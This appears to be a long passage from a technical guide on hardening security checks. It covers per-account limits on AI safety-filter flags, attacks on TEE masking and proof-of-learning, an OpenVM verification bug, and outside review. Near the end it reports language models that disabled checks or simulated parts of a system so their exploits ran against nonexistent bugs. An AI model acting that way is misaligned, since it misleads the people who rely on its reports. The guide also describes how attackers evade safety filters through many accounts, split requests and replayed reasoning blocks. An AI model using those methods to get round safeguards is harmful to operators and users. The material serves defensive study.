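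An attacker can also get around a monthly limit by working slowly. An account that stops at 99 flags each month stays active and contributes 1,188 flags over a year, so 253 accounts are enough. A lifetime limit of 100 would prevent this, but the developer, with five false flags a month, would reach it in under two years. *AdvGuard*, a monitor described in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), makes a similar trade-off. It links related queries within a session and blocks the session when a pattern emerges. To save memory, it keeps only a limited history, so the evidence against a slow caller must build up again in each cycle.

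Limits per payer can be much more effective. If the 3,000 accounts share 30 cards and the limit of 100 applies to each card, the attacker gets 3,000 flags in total, which is 1 per cent of what the search needs.

### Why the limit on failed logins doesn't carry over

Where NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a limit, they also use the number 100. A service must disable a login method after at most 100 consecutive failures on one account, and the user then has to register it again. NIST chose the number to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering an account. A hundred guesses at a six-digit code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

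No similar calculation exists for a filter, because nobody knows the chance that a hundred queries will find a gap in it. The guidelines also advise services to ignore earlier failures after a successful login. That rule would make the limit useless for a filter, because a caller whose requests pass half the time would practically never get 100 flags in a row. The operator has to count all flags within a period instead.

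New accounts make an even bigger difference. Opening another account doesn't give someone guessing a password any more guesses at the account they want to get into. But every account on an AI service queries the same filter, so each new one allows 100 more flags in the same search.

### Delays, vaguer answers and suspension

The operator can slow users down before suspending them. For fingerprints and other biometrics, NIST allows five failures, then requires a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and requires the method to be turned off after 50 failures. Systems that can detect fake biometrics, such as fake fingerprints, get twice as many attempts. An honest user whose queries are occasionally flagged by mistake would hardly notice a similar rule for safety filters.

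In the example, a 30-second wait after each flag would add 104 days to a search through one account, but only 50 minutes if the search were split across 3,000 accounts working at the same time. Delays therefore do little until the operator has linked the accounts and can apply each delay to all of them.

The filter's reply should contain only the verdict, as with a watermark detector. A filter that stops an answer partway also reveals how far the answer got. The service can hide this by holding the answer until the filter has read all of it, but every user then waits longer for the first word. Mistakes in this part of the system can make a good filter ineffective. During Anthropic's first test, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to that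 error.

When the operator suspends an account, it should also revoke the account's API keys and session tokens so that the caller can't keep using them. If the attacker also queried a check that uses a secret key, such as a watermark detector, the operator should change that key too. The filter has no secret key, so the nearest equivalent is to retrain it with the attacker's queries as new examples. A retrained filter may still accept the input the attacker found, so the operator has to test that input.

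Suspended users need a way to appeal, and people like the toxicologist may need a higher limit, which must require a proper identity check. Anthropic reports that fraudsters most often got accounts through its programmes for education, security research and startups, and it has since tightened verification for those programmes.

### Where limits fail

Limits per account depend on accounts being hard to get. Anthropic alleges that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. These customers used the accounts to collect answers, but could also have used them to search for a gap in a filter. If the search in the example were spread over 20,000 accounts, each account would be flagged only 15 times.

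The operator can make accounts more expensive. A non-refundable joining fee of $20 would raise the price of 3,000 accounts to $60,000, but it would also turn away students and people who only want to try the service.

Counting flags doesn't help if the filter never flags anything. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who split a forbidden task into requests that are harmless one by one, send them from accounts the service can't link, and combine the answers elsewhere. Honest users ask for the same pieces of information. If they also use new accounts that the service can't recognise, it can't block the attacker without blocking honest users at the same rate. The paper also proves that if attackers can retry, any policy with a fixed low rate of wrongful blocks will eventually fail.

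In experiments on 91 tasks, Sun and colleagues let each defence block at most 1 per cent of honest requests for the same pieces and 0.5 per cent of unrelated traffic. All ten defences either broke those limits or failed to stop the attacks. An attacker who learned from the allow/block replies succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 47.2 per cent for one who didn't adapt. The proof assumes that accounts can't be linked, but Anthropic's discovery of shared payment methods suggests that real attackers are often careless about this. Sun and colleagues recommend linking identities reliably or imposing a cost for each new one. They also suggest controlling how callers can use the answers.

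An attacker can also prepare an input on a model running on their own computer, where nobody counts the failures, and submit only the finished version. This works only if an input that fools the local model also fools the deployed filter. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests a partial remedy in which an unrelated commercial model scores the same request and the operator looks for disagreement. Text tuned to fool one filter barely changed the scores these models gave. The 19 models that gave usable scores detected between 49 and 96 per cent of 49 attack prompts, so the choice of model matters a great deal. The operator also has to pay for a second score on each request it checks. If the filter itself runs on the customer's device, the attacker can test inputs on it directly and doesn't need a substitute model.

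Query limits also don't stop people from using material that somebody else has already collected, such as the encrypted reasoning blocks that researchers harvested from public transcripts. Nor do they stop people from reusing a published jailbreak. One person may need 600,000 queries and 3,000 accounts to find it, but anyone who reads it on a forum can use it from a new account with no flags. It keeps working until the operator finds the published version and retrains the filter against it.

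## Checking custom protection for model weights and computations

An operator can count a caller's queries only on a machine it controls. A company gives up that control when it installs its model on a customer's device or rents a stranger's graphics processor (GPU) to train a model. Whoever runs the hardware can read its memory, repeat any step as often as they like, and return a made-up result.

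Two technologies address this problem directly. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a sealed-off part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change what runs inside it. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a verifier check that a computation gave a stated result without learning the private data behind it. Both are slow for large models, so designers build custom schemes in which an untrusted machine does most of the computation and a small trusted part hides the secrets or checks the answers.

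### Hiding weights behind a mask

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying vectors (lists of numbers) by matrices (tables of numbers). The matrices contain the weights, which the company wants to keep secret. In a design called TransLinkGuard, the company shuffles the rows of its matrices before delivering them, and only the TEE stores the order. The customer's GPU does the multiplication, but the result is useless unless the TEE has first shuffled the vector to match.

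A GPU that saw the same vector before and after shuffling could work out the secret order. The TEE therefore adds a random vector *m*, called a mask, before it shuffles. If *a* is the original vector and *W* the matrix, then, leaving out the shuffle, the GPU computes (*a* + *m*)*W* and the TEE subtracts the effect of the mask:

$$(a+m)W - mW = aW.$$

A new, completely random mask *m* for each vector hides *a* perfectly. But the TEE needs *mW* to remove the mask, and computing *mW* takes as much work as the multiplication it offloaded to the GPU.

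Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, analyse a tempting way around this. At startup, the TEE stores *K* secret vectors *n*₁ to *n*ₖ and the product of each with *W*. For every request it picks new random coefficients α and computes

$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i n_i, \qquad mW = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i (n_i W).$$

With *K* = 10, this cuts the TEE's computing time per layer of Llama-3 8B, a fairly small open model, from 70 milliseconds to 0.23, and its memory use from 224 megabytes to 0.7.

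The coefficients can take about 2^310 combinations, too many for an attacker to guess a mask. But all the masks lie in the same *K*-dimensional subspace, which an attacker can find without guessing.

### Recovering the secret order

Suppose each vector has three numbers and the TEE uses two fixed mask vectors, which after shuffling are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 3). The attacker controls the GPU and can send the TEE any vector to mask.

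1. The attacker submits (0, 0, 0) twice. The replies contain nothing but masks, say (4, 1, 11) and (2, 5, 19).
2. Both replies lie on the plane 2*x* + 3*y* − *z* = 0. Two fixed vectors span only a plane, so every future mask will lie on it too.
3. The attacker submits (1, 0, 0) and gets back (6, 3, 22). Putting that into the formula gives 12 + 9 − 22 = −1.
4. The mask contributes zero to that result, so the −1 comes from the attacker's own 1. In first place it would have given 2, and in second place 3. The TEE must have moved it to third place.

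One more query, with (0, 1, 0), reveals the rest of the order. In a real model, the attacker needs about *K* queries to find the space of the masks and then one for each position in the vector. Saini and colleagues report these figures for *K* = 10:

| Model | Numbers per vector | Queries per layer | Minutes per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 |
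| Llama-3 70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 |

At that rate, the 32 layers of Llama-3 8B would take just over three hours on a single processor thread, plus some time for a second, shorter shuffle in each layer. The rebuilt model scored the same as the original on a mathematics test. It ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the TEE.

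Query limits would hardly help. The TEE masks one vector per layer for each token, so an honest customer generating 18 tokens per second makes 14,346 such queries in 13 minutes. Refusing the all-zero vector would not help either, because an attacker can submit any vector twice and subtract the replies, leaving only the difference between two masks.

### Finding the hidden test questions

The same shortcut can defeat a check on whether the GPU did its work correctly. Soter and TSQP, two systems for running models on customers' devices, mix test vectors into the real data. The TEE stores the correct answers and treats the session as untrusted if the GPU returns a wrong one. The check works only if the GPU can't distinguish the test vectors from the real data.

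Soter builds each test by combining ten fixed vectors, so all the tests lie in the same ten-dimensional space. To find that space, an attacker records the traffic from about a dozen runs of the model, then from another dozen on unrelated inputs. The real data differs between the two recordings, but the test space appears in both, so standard linear algebra can identify it. The attacker then computes every vector inside that space correctly and falsifies any vector outside it.

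An attacker can carry out this attack with ordinary queries, given enough time. However, Saini and colleagues tested it on random numbers from a normal distribution instead of real model data. Real data from different inputs may overlap more, which could make the tests harder to isolate.

Both attacks ran on the researchers' own simulations of the published protocols. This matters most for TransLinkGuard, because the paper lists Soter, TSQP and a training system called Tempo as explicitly using a fixed set, but says only that TransLinkGuard would need one to run efficiently at scale. The attack on the weights therefore applies to a version of TransLinkGuard that uses a fixed set, and a version with fresh masks would resist it.

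### What fresh masks cost

That slower version is close to unusable. When the TEE computed the effect of a fresh mask each time, Llama-3 8B took 187 seconds to produce the first token after a 128-token prompt, versus 3.6 seconds with the fixed set. With eight requests at once, it produced 0.5 tokens per second instead of 18.6.

Repairs that use fewer resources failed. Building each mask from a random subset of the fixed vectors forces the attacker to collect more samples, but the masks stay in the same space. Storing more vectors slows the attack only in proportion. A set large enough to span all 14,336 dimensions would take about a gigabyte per layer, over four times as much as the matrix.

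Saini and colleagues suggest having a trusted server compute single-use masks and send them to the device, but they don't build or measure this. Even if the TEE generated each mask from a short seed shared with the server, the server would still have to send the mask's effect. For Llama-3 8B, that is 4,096 four-byte numbers per layer, or half a megabyte per token across all layers. At 18 tokens per second, one customer would need a steady 75 megabits per second. The server would also do about a quarter of the model's multiplications, so the company might consider running the model on its own servers instead.

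*SpliTEE* (2026), a design for keeping users' data private from the GPU, computes masks and their effects in advance and uses each only once. This saves time when the model runs but takes up storage. By the same arithmetic, a million tokens from Llama-3 8B would need about half a terabyte. Newer processors and GPUs that can protect a whole model avoid the problem because nothing has to leave the trusted part. Where a company can get such hardware, it is probably a better choice than any masking scheme.

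### Proof-of-learning: a log of the training

Unlike masks, which are meant to protect a finished model, proof-of-learning is meant to show who trained the model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, intended it for settling disputes over a stolen model and for checking that hired machines had done the training the client had paid for.

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, each based on a batch of data. The trainer saves the weights every *k* steps as a checkpoint and records which data it used, along with a signature of each batch. The verifier then follows these steps:

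1. It tests whether the starting weights look like a random draw from the stated distribution.
2. For each pass through the data, it picks the *Q* largest jumps between neighbouring checkpoints.
3. It repeats the *k* training steps behind each of those jumps and accepts if its result is within a distance δ of the trainer's checkpoint.

The verifier has to allow some difference between the original training run and its recomputation because GPUs do not reproduce a run exactly. To save time, it checks only the largest jumps in the weights. This assumes that a forger who splices two training histories together will leave a conspicuous jump where they meet.

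The scheme was secure only if forgery took at least as much computation as training. Jia and colleagues argued that running training backwards from the final weights took at least that much, and the other forgeries they tried failed. They had no proof that covered every forgery method.

### The forgeries of 2022 and 2023

Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021; presented at a security conference in 2022), found a way to fool the verifier without running training backwards. They placed fake checkpoints at equal intervals between random starting weights and the stolen weights, with neighbours less than δ apart. They then altered the training images, invisibly to the eye, until training on them barely changed the weights. When the verifier trained from one checkpoint, it would end up almost where it started, and so within δ of the next.

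Honest training in the test took 78,000 gradient computations (the calculations behind each training step). The forgery took 31 gradient computations per step but had far fewer steps. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, forgeries with between about 1,000 and 4,000 steps passed verification and took less time than honest training.

In 2023, the seven researchers who proposed proof-of-learning, joined by Congyu Fang, published a harsher analysis of it. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) first points out that the earlier forgery relied on checkpoints 100 steps apart and a loose δ, both of which the verifier chooses. When the team made both settings ten times smaller on the harder CIFAR-100 images, the forgery stopped working.

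They then found a forgery that takes less computation and works at any setting. The forger spaces out the checkpoints as before but leaves the data unchanged, and claims that the learning rate, which scales the size of each training step, was close to zero. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which the forger wants to take from 0 to a stolen value of 10, with δ = 0.1. The forger invents checkpoints at 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and so on. When the verifier retrains from 0.05 with almost no learning rate, the weight stays at about 0.05. The claimed next value is 0.10, which is within δ of that. This forgery passes even if the verifier checks every checkpoint, and the forger only has to fill in the numbers.

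Another forgery exploits the rule of checking only the largest jumps. For each pass through the data, the forger does five pieces of real training with a high learning rate, which produces five large jumps, and invents the rest. A verifier that checks the five largest jumps always picks the real ones.

Checking five jumps at random would almost certainly catch this forger. If a pass has 39 jumps and only five are honest, the chance of picking exactly those five is 1 in 575,757. But five random checks would catch a forger who splices histories together with a single false jump only 13 per cent of the time. A verifier could use both methods, although neither would stop the forger with the tiny learning rate.

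To catch that forgery, Fang and colleagues propose shrinking the permitted distance with the size of the step. In the single-weight example, the verifier's own step is practically zero, so the permitted distance is too, and a gap of 0.05 fails. This rule stopped every attack known at the time, but the team could not show that it would stop new ones. They also looked for a way to produce, with little computation, a genuine training history ending at somebody else's weights. They did not find one and could not prove that none exists, because a proof depends on open questions about how training works.

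### Where proof-of-learning stands now

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently prove such a scheme secure, and they recommend relying more on cryptography. A trainer can publish a timestamped hash of the training log before releasing the model, so that a thief's log will have a later date. This helps settle who owns a model, but it is less useful for checking work done on hired machines, because a worker who never trained anything can timestamp an invented log just as easily.

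Later designs build on these repairs. *PoLO* (2025) marks the model at each stage with a watermark derived from the previous saved checkpoint, so a forger can't invent the stages independently. *Training Witnesses* (2026) lists its assumptions about the attacker and argues from them that cheating must disturb many steps, so spot checks can find it. Outsiders can try to refute that argument, whereas the 2021 proposal gave them nothing as definite to test. Until they have tried, a buyer should treat a passed check as supporting evidence that the training took place, not as proof.

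A full cryptographic proof of training would remove the need for a tolerance, but Zhang and colleagues judged the overhead overwhelming. Running a finished model takes less computation than training it, and spot checks can further reduce the work of verifying it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to every intermediate value before the verifier picks a random path through the network and checks each value along it. The server therefore can't steer the verifier towards its honest work, as the forger with five large jumps could. However, a spot check can miss a false value. If the verifier chose evenly among 4,096 values in a layer, a single false one would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of being on the path.

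### A missing check in OpenVM

Even a system whose mathematics is sound can accept false claims if its code leaves something out. OpenVM is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a tool that runs an ordinary program and proves that it ran correctly. One of its libraries lets those programs check pairing equations, which many digital signatures and other proofs rely on.

To check a pairing equation, the program computes a number *f* and tests whether *f*^*h* = 1 for a fixed exponent *h*. On BN254, one of the two curves the library supports, *h* is almost 2,800 bits long, and raising a number to that power inside a proof is very slow. OpenVM therefore used a much faster published shortcut, in which the prover supplies two helper values, *c* and *u*, and the program tests whether *f* · *u* = *c*^λ.

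A small example shows why this works. All arithmetic is mod 13, as RSA's is mod *n*, and the slow test is whether *f*⁴ = 1. In the shortcut, the prover must supply a *c* and a *u* such that *f* · *u* = *c*³, where *u* is 1 or 12.

- For *f* = 8, the statement is true, and the prover can supply *c* = 2 and *u* = 1, since 2³ = 8.
- For *f* = 2, the statement is false, because 2⁴ is 16, which leaves 3. No permitted helper values satisfy the equation.
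- If nobody checks *u*, the prover can supply *c* = 1 and *u* = 7. Then 2 · 7 = 14, which leaves 1, and 1³ is also 1. The program accepts a false statement.

OpenVM's code checked that *c* was not zero but not that *u* belonged to the permitted set. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* explains that a dishonest prover could therefore set *c* = 1 and *u* = 1/*f* and pass off any pairing equation as true. A program that relied on the library to check signatures would have accepted forged ones. The code still had the slow test as a fallback, but it never ran because the fast one had reported success.

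The missing check amounts to testing whether three numbers are zero. OpenVM added it in version 1.6.0. According to zkSecurity, the maintainers rated the flaw critical, while OSV's *CVE-2026-46669* (2026) rates it 8.7 out of 10, or "high". The flaw affected only programs that used this library and was not in OpenVM's own proof system. zkSecurity found it with an AI auditing tool it sells, and its staff then confirmed the result.

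### Which review finds which fault

Proof-of-learning failed because its design was unsound, so even a perfect implementation would have accepted the forgeries and code review would not have exposed them. Finding this kind of flaw takes specialists who have the full design and try to produce forgeries. Trying to prove the design secure also helps. Fang and colleagues listed the assumptions the verifier's security depended on, and based their two forgeries on the ones that didn't hold.

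The masking schemes were based on a sound idea, but a shortcut taken for speed removed their protection. The argument for masking assumes that every mask is new and completely random, which stopped being true once the TEE began building masks from ten stored vectors. A reviewer who reads only the original argument will approve it, so somebody has to compare that argument with the protocol that actually runs, and check after each optimisation what the program now stores, reuses or skips. A simple test would also have revealed the flaw, because twenty masks should span twenty dimensions and with the shortcut they span only ten.

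OpenVM's flaw was an implementation error. Its shortcut was sound in theory, but the code did not enforce all the required conditions. Tests with an honest prover would always have passed, because an honest prover supplies a permitted *u*. To find the error, an auditor has to match each condition of the published theorem to the line of code that enforces it. Tests should also include a dishonest prover that supplies invalid values for everything it can choose.

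One audit can combine these reviews, but readers need to check its scope. zkSecurity's *Audit of OpenVM 2.0* covered the new proof protocol, the argument for its soundness and the verifier's code. That phase of the audit left out several other components, including changes to the kit developers use to build on OpenVM, and reviewed some older files only where they had changed.

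## Getting a design reviewed before and after release

Auditors examine what the owner asks them to, so a review begins with the owner describing what the check should do. The owner then publishes the design, pays specialists to analyse it, lets outsiders attack a copy, rewards those who succeed, answers their reports and publishes the fixes.

### Writing down the claim

For the encrypted reasoning blocks described earlier, a provider could have written:

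- Claim: the service decrypts a block only for the account that received it, and passes it only to models on an approved list.
- Attacker: someone who knows the whole design except the key, has as many accounts as they can pay for, holds blocks that strangers have published, and can call every model the provider sells, through every cloud that sells it.

Writing down exactly what the mechanism is claimed to guarantee takes an afternoon and can expose a flaw before anyone has written code. For example, an engineer who writes that it works for "every model the provider sells" will probably wonder whether the cheapest model can keep a secret. A reviewer can later turn each phrase of the claim into a test. Where possible, the claim should include a number, such as how many queries a forgery ought to take, because "hard to forge" is too vague to refute.

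The exercise misses anything its writers don't think of. The example above doesn't mention the length of a block, which also leaks information. Someone outside the team should therefore read the claim while the design is still easy to change.

### What open competitions caught and missed

Publishing the design lets outsiders test the claim, and public competitions do this most thoroughly. In August 1998, NIST presented 15 candidates for the cipher that became AES and invited cryptographers to attack them. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (1999), in *Status Report on the First Round*, list major attacks on five of them by the following spring. In one candidate, HPC, one in every 256 of the 128-bit keys reportedly had about a billion equivalent keys. These attacks were found before anyone had encrypted anything with the new standard, and none of the five ciphers became a finalist.

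The contest for the SHA-3 hash function was larger. NIST received 64 submissions in October 2008, admitted 51, cut them to 14 and then to five, and chose Keccak in October 2012. Cryptanalysts had broken quite a few of the designs that dropped out, and others were slow.

Even in a competition, reviewers examine some designs more than others. The first AES round produced 28 papers and 56 sets of public comments, yet nobody commented on the security of some candidates. A design may therefore remain unbroken only because nobody has examined it.

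Designs that survive the early rounds of review can still fail later. Bernstein (2023) tracked 69 submissions to NIST's competition for cryptography that resists quantum computers. Within six years, 48 per cent (about 33) had failed, meaning that their smallest version had become easier to break than AES-128. Of those still unbroken after the first round, 25 per cent had failed since, as had 36 per cent of those NIST picked. Bernstein had designs of his own in the contest and often criticises NIST, but the figures are a useful base rate for designs written by specialists. Although public-key schemes are harder to get right than MACs, there is no obvious reason to expect an in-house design to do better.

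Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes a more recent failure in HAWK, an experimental signature scheme that Leiden researchers helped design. HAWK had come through two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000, with light guidance from a researcher who was not a specialist in the field. On the small version HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38, or by a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which removes much of its appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack and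 withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published it.

The competition worked, because the weakness in HAWK was found before anyone deployed the scheme. But it had gone unnoticed through two years of public review, even though finding it took only known mathematical tools. A company that wants to benefit from competitions should adopt a design that won years ago rather than a promising candidate.

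### MIFARE Classic: thirteen years of secrecy

Some owners object that publishing a design helps attackers, and the MIFARE Classic smart card is about the best evidence for their view. The chip maker NXP, then part of Philips, introduced the card in 1994 with a secret cipher called Crypto-1. Transport systems in London and the Netherlands adopted it, as did many office buildings. As far as the public knew, nobody broke the cipher for thirteen years.

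In December 2007, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz showed that they had reconstructed much of the secret cipher in the MIFARE Classic smart card by photographing the layers of its chip under a microscope. The next year, a group at Radboud University worked out the whole design from the messages that cards and readers exchange. After one or two login attempts with a genuine reader, the group could recover the reader's secret key in less than a second on an ordinary computer. An attacker could then clone cards or restore a spent card to its earlier balance.

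The secrecy delayed public attacks, but during those years transport companies bought cards and readers on the assumption that the cipher was good, and they could not repair hundreds of millions of cards with a software update. Reviewers in 1994 could have objected to the 48-bit key before seeing the rest of the design. A key of that length has 2.8 × 10^14 possible values, and a machine that tries a billion a second can try them all in a little over three days.

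Publishing a design is safest before release, when a flaw endangers nobody. Once a service is running, the owner needs time to repair a flaw before anyone publishes the details. Anthropic, for instance, gave HAWK's designers the attack in June and published it at the end of July, although nobody was using the scheme. For a watermark or another check whose published design would help attackers, the owner can show everything to a few reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. These reviewers can find the same design flaws, but outsiders then have to trust the owner's summary of the result.

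### What Apple asked its reviewers to check

Paid specialists bring time and expertise that volunteers may not offer, but they usually examine only what they are asked to examine. On 5 August 2021, Apple announced a system for finding known child-abuse images among photos uploaded to its cloud storage. A neural network called NeuralHash would turn each photo into a 96-bit code that stays the same even after resizing. A cryptographic protocol would then compare these codes with those of the known images, without revealing anything about photos that didn't match. Apple published assessments from outside experts, including the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Benny Pinkas, who analysed the protocol.

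On 18 August, about two weeks after the announcement, a developer published a way to extract NeuralHash from software already on Apple's devices. Within hours, somebody had made a meaningless grey image with the same hash as a photograph of a dog.

Even if the cryptographers' work was entirely correct, it could not prevent this, because the protocol compared whatever codes the network produced. A neural network lets an attacker calculate which small changes to an image move its code closer to a target, so a review of NeuralHash needed someone to try that. Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one, and that a second, private hash and a human reviewer would check any matches. It postponed the system in September, after widespread criticism over privacy, and dropped it in December 2022.

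Audits of zero-knowledge proofs have a similar gap. *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* (Chaliasos, 2026) describes the first two known exploits of live proof circuits, both in 2026. Both were possible because the owners had not properly finished a one-off setup step that the proofs depended on, and neither needed new cryptography. Audits usually leave that step out. One of the exploiters was a friendly team that rescued about $1.5 million. A formal proof, which a computer checks line by line, can fail in the same way if it covers the wrong statement or leaves out a value that the attacker controls.

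Apple opened much more of its next system, Private Cloud Compute, to outside review. The system, announced in June 2024, runs AI requests that are too large for a phone, and Apple claims that nobody, including its own staff, can read them. A phone sends data only to a server that can show it runs software listed in a public log. In October 2024, Apple released a security guide, the source code of some components and a virtual version of the server that researchers can run on a Mac. It also offered up to $1 million for a successful attack.

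Researchers can thus test the claim against the software that Apple runs. They can't inspect the physical servers this way, and Apple published only part of the source code. The log shows only that people could have examined a release, so a customer should ask who examined it.

### Letting outsiders attack a copy

Most companies can do something similar on a smaller scale with a test target, a working copy of the service with its own keys, invented data and a planted secret. Outsiders can attack it without harming customers or losing their accounts. A test target reveals faults that don't appear in a design document, such as an error message that gives away information or a forgotten route around the login. It misses faults caused by differences between the copy and the real service. For example, after the providers fixed the replay of reasoning blocks in their own APIs, the attack still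 worked through Microsoft's cloud.

Publishing deliberately weakened versions also helps, because a partial break is an early warning. Cryptographers study AES with fewer rounds (repetitions of its scrambling step) for this reason, and Anthropic used HAWK-256 to demonstrate an attack that would have been too slow to run on the larger versions. Nechvatal and colleagues discuss using the number of rounds to estimate a security margin. If a cipher needs 10 rounds to resist known attacks and has 12, its margin is 20 per cent. The designer of a custom tag could publish targets with keys of 32, 48 and 64 bits. If somebody breaks the 48-bit version in a thousand queries instead of trillions, the design is leaking the key, and a longer key may not fix the problem.

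A bounty gives people a reason to look for flaws. It should pay for any proof that the written claim is false, since a reporter may find a serious flaw without working out how to exploit it, as happened with HackerOne's timing leak. If six months pass without a report, the check could be sound or nobody could have tried to break it, so the owner should record how many people used the test target and for how long.

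Chaliasos says bounty programmes are now also filling up with a mixture of useful findings, duplicates and worthless AI-generated reports. Asking for a working exploit doesn't filter these as well as one might expect. When zkSecurity, the audit company where Chaliasos works, asked language models to prove their own findings, the models often produced exploits that ran successfully against bugs that didn't exist, because they had disabled checks, replaced helper functions or simulated part of the system. Checking these exploits took longer than reading the original reports. With a test target, the owner can run the exploit against an untouched copy and see whether it returns the planted secret.

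Some companies have responded to the flood of reports by closing their bug bounties. Chaliasos objects that this also shuts out reports of real flaws that every other defence missed, and suggests sorting submissions faster and perhaps penalising worthless ones.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic handled the replay report

In May 2026, Matthew Green reported to OpenAI and Anthropic, through their bounty programmes, that encrypted reasoning could be replayed. According to his post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, OpenAI said the report was not reproducible and Anthropic saw no security implications, and he took this as permission to publish. He still advised both companies to stop encrypted reasoning blocks from working across sessions and accounts, though he couldn't say exactly what harm would follow.

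By August, Panfilov and colleagues had shown the harm, including the exposure of real customers' passwords. They had also recovered harmful information that a model had left out of its visible answer. Before publishing, they gave technical details to the model providers, Microsoft and Hugging Face. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and the researchers say they could not launch the same attacks afterwards. (They attribute the "no security implications" reply to the providers in general, whereas Green attributes it only to Anthropic.)

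The companies had some reason to rate Green's report low. He called his own results undramatic, considered Anthropic's decision fair, and could not reliably read a block. A reviewer who considered only the harm he had demonstrated would have found little. But he had shown that blocks worked across accounts and that a model could read them, and he wrote in his post that OpenAI's blocks also worked on a different model. Together, these findings meant that a stranger could give a customer's private block to whichever model was most likely to reveal its contents.

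The companies should have caught at least the account problem during triage. If either had written down the claim at the start of this section, Green's first result would have contradicted it, whatever he managed to read. Reproducing that result takes two unrelated accounts and one copied block. OpenAI had an account check on some requests by February, so its staff may have tested a route where the check worked. Asking for Green's scripts before closing the report would probably have settled the matter.

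A provider could still have postponed the repair, because tying blocks to accounts inconveniences some legitimate customers. In that case, it could have told customers in May to remove reasoning blocks from any transcript they published. That warning would have taken almost no effort and protected some of their passwords.

### Threatening the people who find flaws

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) ran the music industry's public watermark challenge in 2000 and required anyone who wanted the prize money to sign a confidentiality agreement. A team led by Ed Felten, then at Princeton University, gave up the money to be free to publish. In April 2001, shortly before the team was due to present its paper, the Recording Industry Association of America warned the researchers by letter that publication could expose them to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law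 against circumventing copy protection.

The team withdrew the paper. The industry then denied ever intending to sue, and in June the researchers asked a court to confirm their right to publish. They presented the work in August, and the court dismissed the case in November. The threat delayed the paper by four months and drew far more attention to it. In July 2008, NXP went to court to stop the Radboud group's paper on MIFARE Classic. The Dutch judge refused to block it, reasoning that any damage came from selling a flawed chip, not from describing the flaw.

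Neither threat fixed anything, and the next person to find a flaw may keep quiet or sell it. An owner can reduce that risk by promising in writing not to sue people who follow stated rules, and by including any limits on publication in those rules from the start.

AI companies can also obstruct reviewers unintentionally. During Green's tests, OpenAI's coding tool stopped helping until he uploaded his driving licence. When he moved on to extracting confidential text, both OpenAI's tool and Anthropic's refused, and he switched to a model from another company. A provider that invites outside review needs a quick way to exempt approved researchers from its abuse controls.

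### Publishing the fix

When developers publish a fix, users know what to install and reviewers can test the change. OpenVM's developers included their fix in a numbered release, and zkSecurity believes that every partner building on the software has upgraded. Chaliasos advises teams that find a bug to add a test for it and to extend their automated searches to the whole class of bug. Such a search might have caught the gap in LiteLLM, whose developers blocked a leak for settings that arrived with live requests but not for the same settings in the database.

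Publishing a fix doesn't ensure that anyone installs it. In May 2026, according to Chaliasos, the cryptocurrency network THORChain lost $10.8 million through a known vulnerability in its vaults' signature scheme. The following month, attackers twice stole about $2.2 million from Aztec Connect, a system its developers had already retired. An owner also needs to track who still runs the old version, and to move anything valuable out of a system before retiring it.

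A fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. An item on zkSecurity's news page reports that AI tools now turn Apple's code changes into working exploits very quickly. An owner that runs the service can install the fix everywhere before explaining it. When customers install the software themselves, attackers can study the fix and exploit the flaw against anyone slow to update.

### AI auditors

Language models have made it easier to look for flaws. In zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1*, models found seven genuine bugs in CIRCL, a cryptography library from the internet company Cloudflare. One affected a proof that two secret numbers are equal. The person supplying the proof could choose how strictly the program checked it, and could weaken the check until a false proof had a 50% chance of passing.

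Another bug affected messages that should be readable only by people who meet a policy, such as working in the US and in finance. The library should have split the decryption key between the two conditions, but it gave the whole key to the first. It also wrapped every policy in an outer pair of conditions, the first of which every user met, so anyone with a valid key could read every message. Authorised readers noticed nothing, and a test that checked only whether they could decrypt would have passed.

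*AI meets Cryptography* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) lists four confirmed bugs in another library. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) describes a tool built to check OpenVM. Given only a general prompt, the tool found a flaw in the live proof system protecting $400 million on the Starknet blockchain and forged a proof to confirm it. The companies behind these reports sell or build such tools and mostly describe successes, although Chaliasos admits that zkSecurity's tool missed some bugs that the company's staff found later.

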